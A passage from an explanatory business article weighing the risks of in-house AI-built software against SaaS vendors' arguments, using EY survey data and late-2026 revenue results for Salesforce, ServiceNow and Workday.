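| Higher initial cost | 31% |
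| Lack of in-house talent | 31% |
| Reliability and accuracy of AI | 31% |

Only 8% reported no barriers. The six shares are too close to rank given the survey's margin of error, so shadow IT is not clearly the biggest problem.

These barriers can add costs that the comparison above leaves out. An employee might build a useful tool for tracking customer complaints, copy personal data into it and then leave the company. Somebody then has to discover the tool, decide whether it can legally hold the data, and fix it when it breaks. EY warns that companies can use up quarterly budgets "duplicating software that no one will maintain", and reports signs of burnout among the teams that manage in-house tools.

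Even technology companies have trouble with this. In February 2026 EY polled 500 business leaders in the American technology industry and found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval. About 45% of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the previous 12 months. These figures cover AI use in general, so they don't show how often in-house software causes a leak.

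### The vendors' reply

Software vendors argue that customers pay for much more than code. Gina Mastantuono, ServiceNow's president and finance chief, said that every business "needs a harness for AI", according to *ServiceNow Finance Chief Urges Companies to Set Rules for AI Use* (EconoTimes, 2026). Salesforce has connected its product to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's product marketing chief as saying that the permissions, workflows and controls customers have already set up "carry through" to these tools.

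The vendors have an interest in this argument, but EY's list of barriers supports it, since approval, compliance and security are largely what an established vendor offers. Salespeople who ask ChatGPT about a customer should see only the records they are allowed to see, and a company that builds its own system has to write and test those access rules itself.

Vendors also point to steady renewal rates. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called the seats that customers buy for employees "durable" and said that the company had lengthened its contracts. Revenue provides a check on these claims. For the quarter to 31 October 2026, Salesforce reported $11.63 billion, up 13%. Part of that came from Informatica, a data company it had bought, which contributed $470 million, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Constellation Research's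 *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025) gives revenue of $10.26 billion a year earlier, reported just after the Informatica purchase closed. Growth without Informatica was therefore

(11.63 − 0.47) ÷ 10.26 − 1 ≈ 9%

Salesforce had also grown by 9% the year before, so there is no sign yet of customers leaving in large numbers. The company forecast growth of 8 to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10%. Most of the slowdown from 13% probably comes from comparing with a quarter that already included Informatica.

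ServiceNow's revenue rose 20.5% in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026), but its shares fell more than 24% the day after the results. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* reports that a forecast of slower growth in contracted revenue, from 20.5% to 18.5%, worried investors. Profit also missed expectations, mainly because of lower interest income and the cost of debt from an acquisition, neither of which has much to do with customers writing their own software.

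Results at Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, are less reassuring. Riley (2026), in *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*, reports that subscription revenue grew 12.8%, with 10% growth forecast for the next quarter. Subscription revenue under contract for the following 12 months rose 12.3% to $9.2 billion, while the total under contract rose only 6.1% to $27.5 billion. The difference between the two, which is revenue contracted for later years, grew by only about 3%. Customers may be making shorter commitments to keep their options open, although the timing of large renewals could also explain the slow growth. But Ehsan (2026), in *Workday's AI Sales Tripled and Workday Stock Still Fell 7%*, points out that some customers renewed early, which raised the contracted total.

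Revenue is slow to reflect replacements, because a customer with two years left on its contract keeps paying even if it has started to build its own software. The companies known to have left are also tiny compared with the vendors. Salesforce expects revenue of about $46.3 billion this fiscal year, so it would have to lose more than 11,000 customers of Hank AI's size to lose 1% of that. The late-2026 results are good evidence that there has been no mass departure so far, but they don't show much about what will happen when today's long contracts end.

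### Fewer seats without a replacement

A vendor can lose seats even if its customer builds no software of its own. A company that keeps Workday but employs 10% fewer people because agents do some of their work may need 10% fewer seats. Gerrit Kazmaier, Workday's product chief, said of his company, "I don't think we necessarily need more heads." Ehsan notes that Workday's customers could conclude the same about their own companies.

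Workday has responded by selling AI products on top of its seat contracts. About 30% of its customers license at least one, up from 12% a year earlier, and these products bring in more than $750 million a year, or about 8% of expected subscription revenue. Salesforce has started to report how much work its AI does. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) gives a total of 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period. The task count measures use but doesn't show how Salesforce charges for it.

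Neither company's results show that seat pricing is disappearing, and EY doesn't expect it to. *Five shifts* predicts that vendors will combine a subscription for access, tokens or credits for activity, and fees for completed work. That is compatible with the 82% who expect seat pricing to become "less relevant", and it resembles how AI vendors now bill their largest customers. If EY is right, companies that keep buying software will face metered bills for it too. A personnel department with no experience of usage-based billing may then have to forecast how many tasks its agents will complete.
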